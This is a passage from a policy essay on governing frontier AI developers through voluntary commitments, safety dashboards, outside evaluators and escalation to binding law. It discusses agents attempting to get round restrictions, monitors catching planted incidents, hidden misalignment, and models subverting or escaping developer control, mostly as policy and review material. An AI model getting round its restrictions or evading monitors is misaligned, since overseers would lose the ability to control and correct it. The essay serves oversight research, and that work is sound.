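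Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven of the thirteen companies supplied their own information in 2025. The researchers had to compile it for the other six, which included Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. IBM had the highest score, 95. This score shows that IBM discloses a lot, which is useful, but a company could also score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

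The third project is about safety itself. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. They decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. On its American scale an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. These were the results for summer 2026:

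| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

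"Existential safety" here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Every company that did not answer the survey is in the bottom four. That could be because careless companies don't answer surveys, or because the experts had less information about them and gave them lower scores. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that what companies tell it is true.

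The index also reflects the views of the institute behind it. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, which measures opinion more than conduct. Mistral objected that the grading penalises open-weight models, whose users can add safety controls to suit their own needs. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no full safety framework.

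The index is still the closest of the three to a dashboard. It compares the main rivals twice a year, and 35 of its 37 indicators are unchanged from the previous edition. Its main shortcoming is that most of the results are judgements about documents, so readers can't learn from it how often a company's agents get past their restrictions.

### A dashboard for three invented companies

Suppose the fictional Model Safety Office publishes the following figures for Larkfield and two rivals, Pellam and Ostrey. The planted incidents are fake incidents used to test each company's monitoring.

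| Indicator, July to September | Larkfield | Pellam | Ostrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a restriction, per 10,000 test tasks | 16 | 22 | 9 |
| Reported incidents per million agent actions | 6 | 2 | Not reported |
| Planted incidents caught | 60% | 10% | Not reported |
| Known faults fixed within 30 days | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Hours outside testers needed to defeat the safeguards | 40 | 12 | 30 |
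| Serious audit findings overdue | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A journalist in a hurry might rank the companies from first to third on each row, skip the blanks and average the ranks. Ostrey would come first with 1.75, Pellam second with 1.83 and Larkfield last with 2.0, so the headline "Larkfield bottom of safety table" would accurately describe the calculation.

An editor then suggests counting "not reported" as last place. Ostrey's average becomes 2.17, which drops it from first to last, and Pellam takes first. The ranking changes because two blank entries are scored differently, even though no company has changed its conduct.

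Both rankings make Pellam look better than it is. Pellam reports a third as many incidents as Larkfield, but its monitors catch only 10% of planted incidents, compared with 60% at Larkfield. Adjusting for that gives about 20 incidents per million actions at Pellam (2 ÷ 0.1) and 10 at Larkfield (6 ÷ 0.6). Pellam's 95% repair rate is also misleading because it covers only the faults that were found. Pellam might have found 20 faults and fixed 19, while Larkfield found 200 and fixed 140. Pellam's safeguards were also the quickest to fail.

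Nobody can tell why Ostrey's entry is blank. Ostrey may be hiding a terrible quarter, or its logs may not record agent actions in the way the Office asked. The dashboard should therefore show the reason for each blank, such as "refused", "not measured" or "withheld for security", and how many quarters the blank has lasted.

The Office could prevent most of the other misreadings by printing the adjusted incident rate with its margin of error, and the number of faults beside the percentage fixed. It should probably not publish an overall rank. However, other people will calculate one, and simple grades reach far more readers than a table with margins of error. The Yelp study suggests a compromise in which the Office leaves most of the table unranked but attaches a conspicuous warning to a few serious failures, such as two consecutive quarters without incident figures.

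### Objections and remedies

Some safety figures are useful to attackers. Publishing that Pellam's safeguards fail after 12 hours and Larkfield's after 40 would show anyone seeking help with a cyberattack which safeguards are weaker. The usual remedy is a confidential annex. The Office might publish a broad range, such as "under 24 hours", and send the exact figure and the method of attack only to the company and a few approved experts. It could release more once the company had fixed the weakness.

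It is easy to hide embarrassing information in an annex. The American framework for testing frontier models is an extreme case, since officials have kept all of it from the public. To limit this, the regulator could publish a list of what each company has withheld and why, and let someone other than the company decide whether the reason is good enough.

Selective disclosure is a problem whenever participation is voluntary. According to the economic theory of unravelling, though, a regulator hardly needs to compel companies to disclose. The best company publishes its results to distinguish itself from the rest. The second-best then publishes so that nobody mistakes it for something worse, and so on until only the worst company is silent and everyone knows it is the worst.

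Evidence from restaurants gives mixed support for voluntary disclosure. Some cities in Los Angeles County were slow to make hygiene grade cards compulsory, so for a while restaurants there could choose whether to display them. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as where the cards were compulsory. But they warned that owners may have expected the rule to become compulsory soon. If so, the finding supports voluntary disclosure backed by a credible threat of a binding rule, as dialogue-based governance proposes, rather than voluntary disclosure alone.

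In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their inspection grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to an online grade. Among A-grade restaurants, the better ones tended to post less than the weaker ones, so those that didn't post were not simply the worst. The paper suggests that the best restaurants may have withheld their grades to signal that they didn't need to prove themselves. A leading AI developer with a strong reputation could withhold its results for the same reason, and readers would then be wrong to assume the results were bad. Compulsory reporting would remove this ambiguity.

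Box-ticking is already visible in existing scorecards. Five of the ten "information sharing" indicators in the AI Safety Index concern whether a company has signed, endorsed or answered something, including whether it has filed a report under the OECD framework. A company can therefore improve its record on the Index by submitting unverified answers under the OECD framework. A dashboard can avoid some of this by favouring results over paperwork, though companies can game results too.

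The objection about candour is perhaps the most serious for a system that depends on voluntary reports. Larkfield came last in the journalist's table largely because it looked harder for problems. Publishing detection rates and comparing each company mainly with its own past results both help. The regulator could also give new indicators a trial year in which it publishes only the industry total, so that companies can find their problems before anyone ranks them.

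These remedies are of little use if the figures are false. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report. In Los Angeles, government inspectors visited the restaurants and awarded the grades, whereas a dashboard built from voluntary reports would rely on developers to assess themselves.

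An outside auditor need not check every figure. Each quarter, it could pick two of the six without warning and trace them back to the company's logs. The dashboard could then mark each figure as checked or as the company's own claim. This would cost far less than a full audit, and companies would not know which figures they could exaggerate without being caught.

The auditors' work would need checking too. The Transparency Policy Project, citing Ho's research, reports grade inflation among restaurants in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Two auditors examining the same AI company could disagree as much, so the regulator should assign the auditors itself and occasionally have two of them check the same figure separately.

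## Periodic review and the record of AI companies' promises

An auditor can confirm that Larkfield's agents made 16 attempts per 10,000 test tasks to get round a restriction. Somebody still has to decide whether 16 is good enough. In a periodic review, a named body makes that decision on a schedule. A government that sets one up has four choices to make:

- Who judges. The regulator probably knows the most, but if it designed the voluntary programme it may be reluctant to find that the programme failed. A national audit office would have less at stake.
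- On what evidence. Reviewers might rely on what companies publish, or they might also read internal records, question staff and run their own tests.
- How often. A yearly review may end up judging models that companies have already replaced. A monthly one would mostly pick up chance variation, because serious incidents are rare.
- Against what sufficiency test. This is the standard that separates enough progress from too little.

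### Four sufficiency tests

A test can assess whether a company has reached a fixed level, how far it has moved from its own baseline, how it compares with the best performer, or whether it did better than it would have done anyway. Suppose the Model Safety Office applies one test of each kind to the three companies on its dashboard. Each figure is the number of attempts to get round a restriction per 10,000 test tasks, so lower is better.

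| | Larkfield | Pellam | Ostrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Result after a year | 16 | 22 | 9 |
| Estimated result without the programme | 16 | 45 | 9 |
| Absolute level: 20 or fewer | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Change from baseline: down by at least half | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Best performer: no more than 1.5 times the lowest result | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| What would have happened anyway: at least 25% below the estimate | Fail | Pass | Fail |

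Pellam and Ostrey get opposite results on every test. Pellam's agents are the worst behaved of the three, but Pellam had no plans to improve them until the Office asked. Ostrey had good controls before the programme began and has hardly changed them since. Larkfield more than halved its figure, but it had ordered the new controls before it received the Office's first letter.

The absolute test is closest to what the public cares about, because an agent that behaves badly can still be unsafe even if it has improved since last year. But for most of the risks from frontier models, nobody knows what level is safe. A baseline test avoids that problem but penalises companies that started well. The best-performer test sets a standard that one company has shown to be achievable. However, every company could pass it while the whole industry was unsafe, and the leader's rivals could fail it because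 the leader improved.

The fourth test depends on an estimate, which the Office might base on companies' earlier plans or on similar developers outside the programme. The Los Angeles restaurant grades show how badly such an estimate can go wrong. Still, a government deciding whether to keep asking companies needs to know whether its requests have made a difference, and the other three tests don't measure that.

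The absolute test therefore seems better suited to individual companies, and the fourth test to the programme as a whole. In the example, the three results add up to 47, against an estimated 70 without the programme, and the entire difference comes from Pellam. The Office could reasonably conclude that its programme works and that Pellam's agents are still not safe enough. But it should choose its tests before it sees any results, because choosing among four tests afterwards would let it justify almost any verdict.

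### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

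Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, which also makes it hard for a company to be sure what it promised.

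The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let an official testing body examine their models. This is a poor result for plans to base regulation on voluntary reports.

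The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies hardly develop models of their own, and others may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. But the need for secrecy does not fully excuse them, because at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators.

Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, had the highest average score, 92%. Half of the companies got full marks automatically because they did not make models that produce pictures or sound. The other eight averaged 84%.

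A company received a point in this study if the researchers found a company document describing a practice, though the document may be false or the practice may not work. A company that claims to restrict access to its weights but leaves the password on a shared drive would get the point. A company with excellent security would not get it if it had published nothing about that security. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for child protection because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

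The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have promised what they were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough, and that companies report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

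### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a set date. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

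The deadline had some effect. Wildeford reported from Paris in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks around the time of the summit, and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. xAI published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August.

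In 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had frameworks that Stelling and colleagues could assess. Mistral, which signed in Seoul, still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The twelve frameworks were also weak, scoring between 8% and 35% on Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria. Hardly any company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, although this was central to what they had all promised. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would still have scored only 52%, so a best-performer test would have been far too lenient here.

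Some companies have also weakened their published commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. That may be right, but the competition was already well known when Anthropic made the promise. The same revision increased scrutiny of the company by introducing regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review.

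A reviewer who checked only whether OpenAI and Anthropic had a framework would have scored each company the same before and after these changes. A review must therefore keep the old versions, compare them with the new ones, and ideally ask the company to explain each commitment missing from the new version.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Public documents alone cannot show whether a company's claims are true. The most informative attempts to check such claims so far are METR's reviews of the reports that Anthropic introduced in February.

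Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic's model Claude contributed a review of the assessment, which is unusual because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

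METR gave a more independent opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

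METR's own evidence was also limited. Its review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not investigate the company independently. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes in wording and method.

A verdict that a model is safe mostly because it cannot yet do serious damage will not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. It drew on much more access to private data and covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too fast for people to control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This suggests that a verdict based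 on limited capabilities needs frequent renewal, though the second review does not refute the first, because skill at research is different from skill at deceiving people.

The November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. That delay is long for a regulator, because a developer can train and release a better model in the meantime. A regulator could partly address this by asking for a short update whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model internally.

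Anthropic also sets the thresholds. Its August report lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. Thresholds sometimes need to change as people learn more. But if the company can revise the sufficiency test between reviews, it should have to report its results under both the old and new tests.

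METR's criticism has had some influence. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version in response. A regulator would want roughly this result from a review, but Anthropic could have ignored the criticism.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a problem that better access would not solve. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. A financial auditor can apply existing accounting rules, whereas METR has to work out some of the rules as it goes.

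### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. An evaluator who sees only the model cannot tell, for instance, whether the company's monitors cover all of its internal use.

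The alternative is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this approach and urged other developers to do the same, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison slightly overstates the independence of embedded evaluators, because bank supervisors work for a public authority and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings.

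Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, and that Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds.

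On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access as well. Six METR staff have this access, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. These terms are clearly better than those of the October misalignment review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard, because Anthropic pays for its work.

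Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations, each with a defined task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
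| METR at Anthropic | Assess risk, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert human control; six staff for four months | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Its own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
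| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's internal alignment tests for six weeks | Its own findings | As for METR |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine the inner workings of models to help monitor and fix training | Lessons as the work goes on | As for METR; most findings are for OpenAI's researchers |

The rule about staff conversations is the strangest. If an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified remarks, but gives it some control over the kind of evidence that might contradict its official account.

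*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. METR has a similar right in its work at Anthropic, and used it in November to disclose the heavy redactions in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers of that assessment knew what kind of material was missing, but had to rely on METR's account of what it contained.

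NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators, and adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce's project is also narrow, covering how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That is a useful question for a six-week project, which is too short to check a company's overall conduct.

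The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that it has no authority which Anthropic cannot take away. METR's critical October review came a month after the essay and is some evidence that the ties have not made METR timid. The ties could still affect what it chooses to investigate, and readers could not easily tell. The objection about authority holds regardless of what METR publishes.

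### Going further than the law, for now

The best argument for these arrangements is that no American law requires anything like them. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but does not make them let anyone work inside the company with access to training records. Voluntary action might also be faster than legislation. Amodei made the pledge in September, and METR's team had started by mid-October. Google and Meta have cooperated too, joining Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control.

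Voluntary access might also make later legal rules easier to establish. Wildeford argues that legislators can copy a practice with more confidence once companies have shown that it works. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent also often look at what similar companies do. If most leading developers had embedded evaluators, a developer without them might find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

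The counterargument is that a company can stop whenever it likes. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a more complicated world. Competition could undermine embedded evaluation in the same way, because a developer that refuses evaluators saves time and avoids embarrassment.

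A company can withdraw without announcing it. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so their access will end unless OpenAI agrees to more. The programme already offered less than Altman had pledged nine weeks earlier. A company also has the strongest reason to end an evaluation when access matters most, which is when the evaluators are about to find something that would delay a valuable model.

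On balance, the late-2026 agreements are a good way to learn what a reviewer needs to see, but a weak reason for a government to delay legislation. They would be a better reason to wait if companies made them harder to leave. A regulator could ask each developer to publish its contracts with evaluators, give six months' notice before ending or narrowing their access, and let them publish a final report when their access ends. It could also announce that it will hold an early review of any company that breaks these terms.

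## Escalating to binding rules

A developer that can end an evaluator's access at any time will maintain it only while ending it would be worse for the developer. Some of the pressure to maintain access might come from customers or staff, but in dialogue-based governance most of it is supposed to come from the threat of binding rules. Economists who study voluntary pollution agreements have a simple way to work out how much effort such a threat can get from companies.

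### What a threat is worth

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that asks a polluter to clean up voluntarily under the threat of legislation. In simplified form, if binding rules would follow a refusal with probability p and would cost the company C, refusing has an expected cost of p × C. The company will therefore accept voluntary measures only if they cost no more than that.

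If C is 100, a p of 0.5 supports effort worth 50, and a p of 0.1 supports only 10. Segerson and Miceli found that a more probable law generally produces more voluntary effort. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

The product p × C is a ceiling on the company's voluntary effort, and the bargain may settle well below it. A weak threat also gives the regulator good reason to accept a feeble offer, for example if it expects a refusal to have no consequence nine times out of ten. But 50 spent on voluntary effort may improve safety more than 50 spent on complying with a law, because the company can choose the cheapest methods.

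The relevant p is the company's own estimate, so a regulator can't strengthen its position just by threatening something drastic. If a ban would cost a developer 400 but its managers put the chance of a ban at 2%, the expected cost is only 8.

Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose the cost of 100 is 20 a year for the next five years. If the rules took three and a half years to arrive, the company would pay for only the last year and a half, or 30. With p at 0.5, it would accept effort worth 15 instead of 50. A developer that expects to build an unbeatable lead in the meantime might accept even less.

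### When one company can rely on another

The calculation also assumes that a company's own refusal brings on the rules. In an industry with several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to keep the legislature away. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns 100. The regulator sets a target for their combined emissions and will tax both factories if they miss it. These are their profits after any tax:

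| | Target of 16 units | Target of 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut equally | 96 each | 84 each |
| Only one cuts | 84 for that factory, 100 for the free rider | 36 for that factory, 100 for the free rider |
| Neither cuts, so both pay the tax | 64 each | 36 each |

With the easier target, a factory whose rival refuses to help still earns more by making the whole cut itself (84) than by paying the tax (64). But a factory whose rival will make the whole cut earns the most (100) by doing nothing. So one factory makes the whole cut, and the industry meets its target. With the tougher target, a factory that makes the whole cut alone earns 36, the same as under the tax. It then has no incentive to make the cut, and the agreement may collapse.

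AI is a harder case than emissions, where one factory can make up for its neighbour by cutting twice as much. AI developers often can't compensate for each other in this way, because extra care by one doesn't prevent the damage if a single escaped model from another is enough to cause it.

The obvious remedy is to escalate against each company separately. If each factory paid the tax only when it missed its own share, both would cut, since 96 is better than 64. The fictional Model Safety Office instead made reporting compulsory for all five developers because of one. That was defensible because reporting costs little for a company that already does it, but imposing an expensive rule this way would be much less fair.

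### How voluntary effort can forestall a law

A threat can also work so well that nobody carries it out. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final version published in 2000) models how companies might bring this about deliberately. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up. The public then decides whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a stricter law, which the companies would lobby against.

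The companies need to do only enough voluntarily to make campaigning for a law not worthwhile. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 60, but winning it would cost 25. The public would gain 35 overall, so voluntary measures worth slightly more than 35 would prevent a campaign. Companies needn't do anything if organising is very expensive, and they may stop trying to prevent a campaign if organising is very cheap, because the measures required would cost them too much.

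Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation limited. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, after Congress made companies publish them. They were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after a correction for the possibility that pollution leads people to join. The overall fall is only suggestive, because nobody had collected figures before 1987, but the comparison between states fits the theory that companies respond to the prospect of regulation. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* also found that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments had little effect.

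Maxwell and colleagues argue that forestalling a law through voluntary measures can leave both companies and the public better off. The public could still campaign for a law, so if it chooses not to, it must prefer the voluntary measures to a law won through the expense and effort of a campaign. This argument only works if the voluntary measures are permanent, as Maxwell and colleagues assume and as they are when a company builds cleaner machinery. A promise about AI safety is much easier to reverse, and Anthropic dropped a central one in February 2026. A developer could behave well until legislators lost interest and then relax its safety measures. The public also has to know what it is giving up, which the information gap makes difficult.

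In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) let the regulator choose how hard to push for a law. Pushing takes staff, evidence and political favours, so a regulator pushes less when there is less to gain. A company can therefore reduce the pressure for a law by making a modest improvement before negotiations start.

Suppose full rules would be worth 100 to the public, and achieving a probability p of passing them costs the regulator 100 × p². The regulator's best choice of p is then 0.5. With C at 100, the company would concede up to 50. Now suppose the company first spends 20 on measures that deliver 60 of the public benefit. Only 40 remains to be gained, so the regulator's best p falls to 0.2. If talks fail, the company faces a 20% chance of paying 100 and an 80% chance of staying at 20, which averages 36, so its early spending has lowered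 the most it would concede from 50 to 36.

In this model, such early effort makes society worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. This is a difficulty for dialogue-based governance, which relies on negotiation. However, the result depends on the regulator controlling the probability p. When Fleckinger and Glachant fixed p and let the regulator influence only how strict the law would be, the early effort made no difference to welfare.

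### Making the promise optional and the penalty real

One way to discourage companies from dropping their promises is to penalise them for doing so. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary game, a model in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

Two developers race for a large prize. In every round, each either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them brings a risk of disaster, which would wipe out everything the careless developer had gained. If s is the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one, there are three zones:

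- The chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s). Developers take precautions out of self-interest.
- The chance is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Both would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to rush.
- The chance is below 1 − 1/s. Rushing is better for both.

With s at 1.5, as in the main examples, the boundaries are about 78% and 33%.

Punishing everyone who skips precautions can help in the middle zone, but it suppresses useful risk-taking in the lowest zone. A regulator rarely knows which zone it is in, particularly early in a technology's life. Han and colleagues therefore let the developers commit to taking precautions before the race, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that commits and then skips precautions is slowed down by its rival or an outside institution, while one that refuses to commit can rush without penalty.

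Refusing to sign still has a drawback, because the most successful signatories in the middle zone are careful only with other signatories and rush against everyone else. In the results, developers that refuse and rush dominate when the risk is low, careful ones dominate when it is high and across most of the middle zone, and the over-regulation disappears. But when punishing a cheat does the punisher a lot of harm, some developers sign and cheat.

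The attractive result assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which fits frontier AI badly. Under this assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. If the model included harm to the public, the range of conditions under which regulation does harm would shrink and might disappear.

The model also assumes that someone will detect broken commitments and impose the penalty. The 2023 White House commitments had no mechanism for this, and neither does the 2026 Joint Commitment. The paper therefore supports enforceable promises but gives little support for relying on unenforced ones. California's SB 53, which penalises developers for breaking their own published plans, is closer to what Han and colleagues describe, although it requires large developers to have a plan.

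### Choosing the trigger

A penalty also needs a trigger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, prominent AI researchers and social scientists proposed rules that a legislature passes in advance and that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. The requirements relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could therefore support the same law, since those who expect slow progress would also expect the strict parts not to take effect.

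The table compares that idea with three other triggers.

| Trigger | Likely errors | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| An official or legislature decides | Waits for a disaster, or overreacts to one | The decision-maker, by doing nothing |
| A fixed date | Arrives too late for a sudden danger, or burdens companies that have already done enough | The legislature, by voting to postpone it |
| A missed indicator | Mistakes chance for failure, or misses a failure because a company gamed the figure | Companies, by withholding data; reviewers, by excusing the result |
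| A capability appears | Tests miss the capability, or the threshold measures the wrong thing | Whoever runs the test or certifies its result |

Courts can block any of the four if the law behind it is weak. The important difference is how much effort it takes to stop escalation. If an official has to decide, the official can stop it by doing nothing, and nobody has to explain why. If the law already sets a date, anyone who wants a delay has to ask for it in public and win a vote. A fixed date is therefore hard to avoid, but it doesn't adjust to new evidence.

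Using a missed indicator as the trigger does tie escalation to evidence, but it can produce false alarms. Suppose the Model Safety Office escalates whenever a company records more than 20 attempts to get round a restriction per 10,000 test tasks. A company whose agents truly average 20 would exceed the limit in about 44% of tests by chance alone. Requiring two misses in a row would cut that to about 19% but delay escalation by another quarter. The Office would also have to count missing figures as a miss, or a company in trouble could avoid escalation by not reporting.

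A capability trigger is the only one of the four designed to take effect before harm occurs, but it is also the hardest to build. Because tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability, Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins. A trigger based on training compute avoids the need for these tests, but Anthropic's recent models show how quickly developers can learn to get more capability from less compute.

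Combining triggers could reduce these weaknesses. A law could take effect on a fixed date unless a named body publicly certified that progress had been sufficient, and earlier if a model crossed a capability threshold. Companies would then have a reason to support the body's review and supply good data for it. The body might still certify too readily, but it would be publicly responsible for the decision.

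Until such laws exist, Bengio and colleagues want developers to publish "if-then" commitments, which state the specific safety measures they will take if they find specific dangerous abilities. The Seoul commitments were meant to work this way, but most companies were vague about which abilities would trigger the measures.

### Forty-two months

If a serious problem appears just after a yearly review, the regulator may have to wait 12 months for the next one. If that review finds too little progress, a legislature might need another 18 months to pass a law, which is optimistic for a major one. A further 12 months might pass before anyone can enforce it, the same length as the European Union's first year of duties without fines. The total delay would be 42 months.

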